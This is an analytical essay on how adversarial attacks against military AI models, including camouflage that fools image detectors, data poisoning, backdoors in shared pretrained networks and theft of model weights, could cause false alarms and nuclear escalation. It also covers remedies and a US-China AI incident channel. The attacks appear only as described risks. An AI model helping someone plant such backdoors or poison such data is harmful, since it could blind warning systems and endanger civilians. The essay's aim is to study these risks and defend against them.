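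Warning systems raised false alarms long before machine learning. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing, but fighter aircraft had already taken off. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow explained that engineers cannot design such failures out of complex systems because small faults in many closely linked parts combine in ways nobody foresaw. Kunertova applies his term "normal accidents" to failures of military AI.

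A's trouble finding the cause is due more to the model. When American computers again reported missiles in June 1980, engineers traced the fault to a computer chip, but A's engineers will find no broken part. They will see the covers if they look at the pictures, but an attacker could also use covers to fool the model, so even the correct explanation leaves A unsure of B's intentions.

A crisis also changes how likely it is that an error is an attack. In the earlier attribution example, an error that the forensic test flagged was an attack about 14% of the time. If the crisis makes attacks ten times as frequent, that figure rises to 62%. But forces in a crisis also move equipment, put up covers and fly at odd hours, and the model has rarely encountered such conditions. If ordinary faults also become three times as frequent, the figure is only about 35%. Analysts under pressure will probably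 suspect an attack before they consider an ordinary fault.

B cannot easily prove its innocence. Jervis showed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe about a rival, and to assume that its actions are more planned than they are. A would expect a denial from B whether or not B was guilty. B also cannot explain what A's software missed unless A reveals it, and cannot run A's model to show that the covers caused the failure by accident. B could reassure A by removing the covers while a satellite is overhead, but it may be unwilling to expose its launchers during a dispute.

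A now takes precautions by putting bombers on alert and sending reconnaissance aircraft along B's coast. B's commanders think A is preparing to attack, so they move their launchers out of the bases, which makes the original false report true. These reactions don't depend on a model. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described how each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's, even if neither wants war.

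However, models could make the exchange faster. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warns that military AI outside nuclear systems may shorten decision time, and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. If B also used a model to interpret A's alerts, the two systems might react to each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Adversarial attacks and AI systems* compares this to stock-market "flash crashes" caused by runaway interactions between trading programs. Markets now have rules to contain such interactions, but two hostile armed forces have no common authority to impose them.

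### Intrusions to study a rival's model

States may also break into a rival's networks for reasons unrelated to starting a war. B might want a copy of A's model to learn whether it can find B's launchers, or whether it is unreliable enough to cause a false alarm. If A discovers the intrusion, it cannot see this motive and knows only that someone had access to a system it would need in a war, and that the same access could be used to alter the system or shut it down.

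Ben Buchanan described the general problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). States break into each other's networks partly to defend themselves, but the victim cannot tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. Gaining access can take months, so intruders often start long before a crisis, and the victim may discover them during one. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into unclassified Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had helped them.

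If A has stored a hash of its model's weights, it can check within minutes whether anyone has changed them. If they are unchanged, this intruder did not plant a backdoor in them. But B may have copied the weights, and it could use the copy either to protect its launchers or to rehearse a disguise for the opening hours of a war. A could retrain the model to make the copy less useful, but that could introduce new errors during a crisis.

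### Systems that also serve nuclear forces

A satellite that detects missile launches by their heat can warn of both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy that blinds the satellite to protect its own conventional missiles therefore also weakens the victim's warning of a nuclear attack. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies space systems that combine nuclear and conventional warning in this way as a particular concern. The danger, which Acton analysed in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), does not require machine learning. The 2018 US nuclear posture review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

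RAND Europe's concern about accidental attacks on nuclear command is mostly about this older problem. Models add a connection that no network diagram would show, because two systems with no cable between them may rely on the same pretrained network or training pictures. If B planted a backdoor in either to hide its tanks, the backdoor might also affect A's nuclear warning software, and B would have no way of knowing. Homeland Security Newswire warns that a force that poisons data only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

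Some attacks on models could make a crisis safer. SIPRI warns that autonomous systems able to find and destroy nuclear weapons may threaten a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an attack. A state that expects to lose its launchers has an incentive to use them early, and panels that hide the launchers from these systems reduce that incentive.

The effect on the other side depends on whether it knows that its detector can be fooled. Suppose B has 20 nuclear launchers and A's detector has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. A then has about a 36% chance of finding all 20. If panels that fool the detector reduce the chance to 80% per launcher, A's chance of finding them all falls to about 1%. A has little reason to attempt a disarming strike if it knows this. If it doesn't, it will still believe that its chance is 36%, and a desperate leader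 might strike at those odds.

RAND Europe found that perceived vulnerability undermines a country's defence. Doubts about a model that finds tanks may encourage an aggressor, but a country's doubts about its own model for finding an enemy's nuclear launchers can discourage it from striking first.

### Working without the model

RAND Europe and Kunertova both want armed forces to be able to keep operating when their models fail. RAND Europe recommends recovery plans and fallback options. Kunertova recommends rehearsed backup systems and exercises in which troops face ambiguous data and damaged sensors, so that they learn to question AI outputs without slowing down too much.

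In the covered-launcher case, A could ask analysts to look at the pictures themselves. If B has 300 sites and each picture takes five minutes, five analysts could finish in five hours. This would work even if investigators could not tell whether the model had malfunctioned or been attacked. B would notice bombers going on alert, but it would probably not notice analysts checking pictures. But A needs to have kept enough trained analysts, and Kunertova warns that people may lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines.

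RAND Europe also recommends sharing information about incidents with allies and reviewing serious ones afterwards, which would take longer to help. With good records, A could measure how often models fail in a crisis instead of guessing. Shared reports would also let one force learn from another's mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the relationship between AI and stability may change as knowledge and experience grow. But every report documents a weakness, so a country worried about its credibility will be tempted to withhold reports of its worst incidents.

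### Red lines

The two studies differ most on how much to tell an adversary. RAND Europe wants governments to develop clear red lines, response options and communication channels with rivals. Kunertova wants NATO members to agree among themselves on thresholds, how to attribute attacks, and who may respond when time is short. They would have to decide, for instance, whether poisoning an adversary's data counts as an offensive cyber operation. But she would keep the precise thresholds and the inner workings of sensitive systems secret from rivals, a policy she calls deterrence by ambiguity.

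Ambiguity makes sense for a model that finds tanks, but it protects nuclear warning poorly because a rival cannot avoid interfering with systems it doesn't know about. A government could announce that it will treat any interference with nuclear warning as extremely serious, without revealing how the systems work. It could also separate the models and data used for nuclear warning from conventional ones as far as possible.

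Such a rule has precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Their 1972 arms-control agreements prohibited interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance, and deliberate concealment that would impede those checks. Soviet officials later complained about shelters over American missile silos. The United States said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but eventually made them smaller after the two governments discussed them in a joint commission.

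The dispute over the shelters closely resembles the invented one over B's covers, and the two governments settled it without either having to prove its intentions. But they had a treaty, a standing commission and years to talk, while A and B have one evening. China was not a party to these agreements.

### The US-China channel

After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

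In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

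The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with AI that causes harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an autonomous agent breaking into websites would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

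An attack on a model fits these descriptions poorly because the AI is the target. A might therefore have no agreed way to report that its launcher count was wrong. It would also have a good reason to stay silent, since reporting the error would reveal to B that the model can be fooled. The military memorandum may be more useful here, because A's officers could ask B where its launchers were without mentioning the model.

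A channel also works only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if B answered, A might not believe an explanation about a storm. B would be more persuasive if it told A when its crews would pull back the covers, so that A's satellite could count the launchers.
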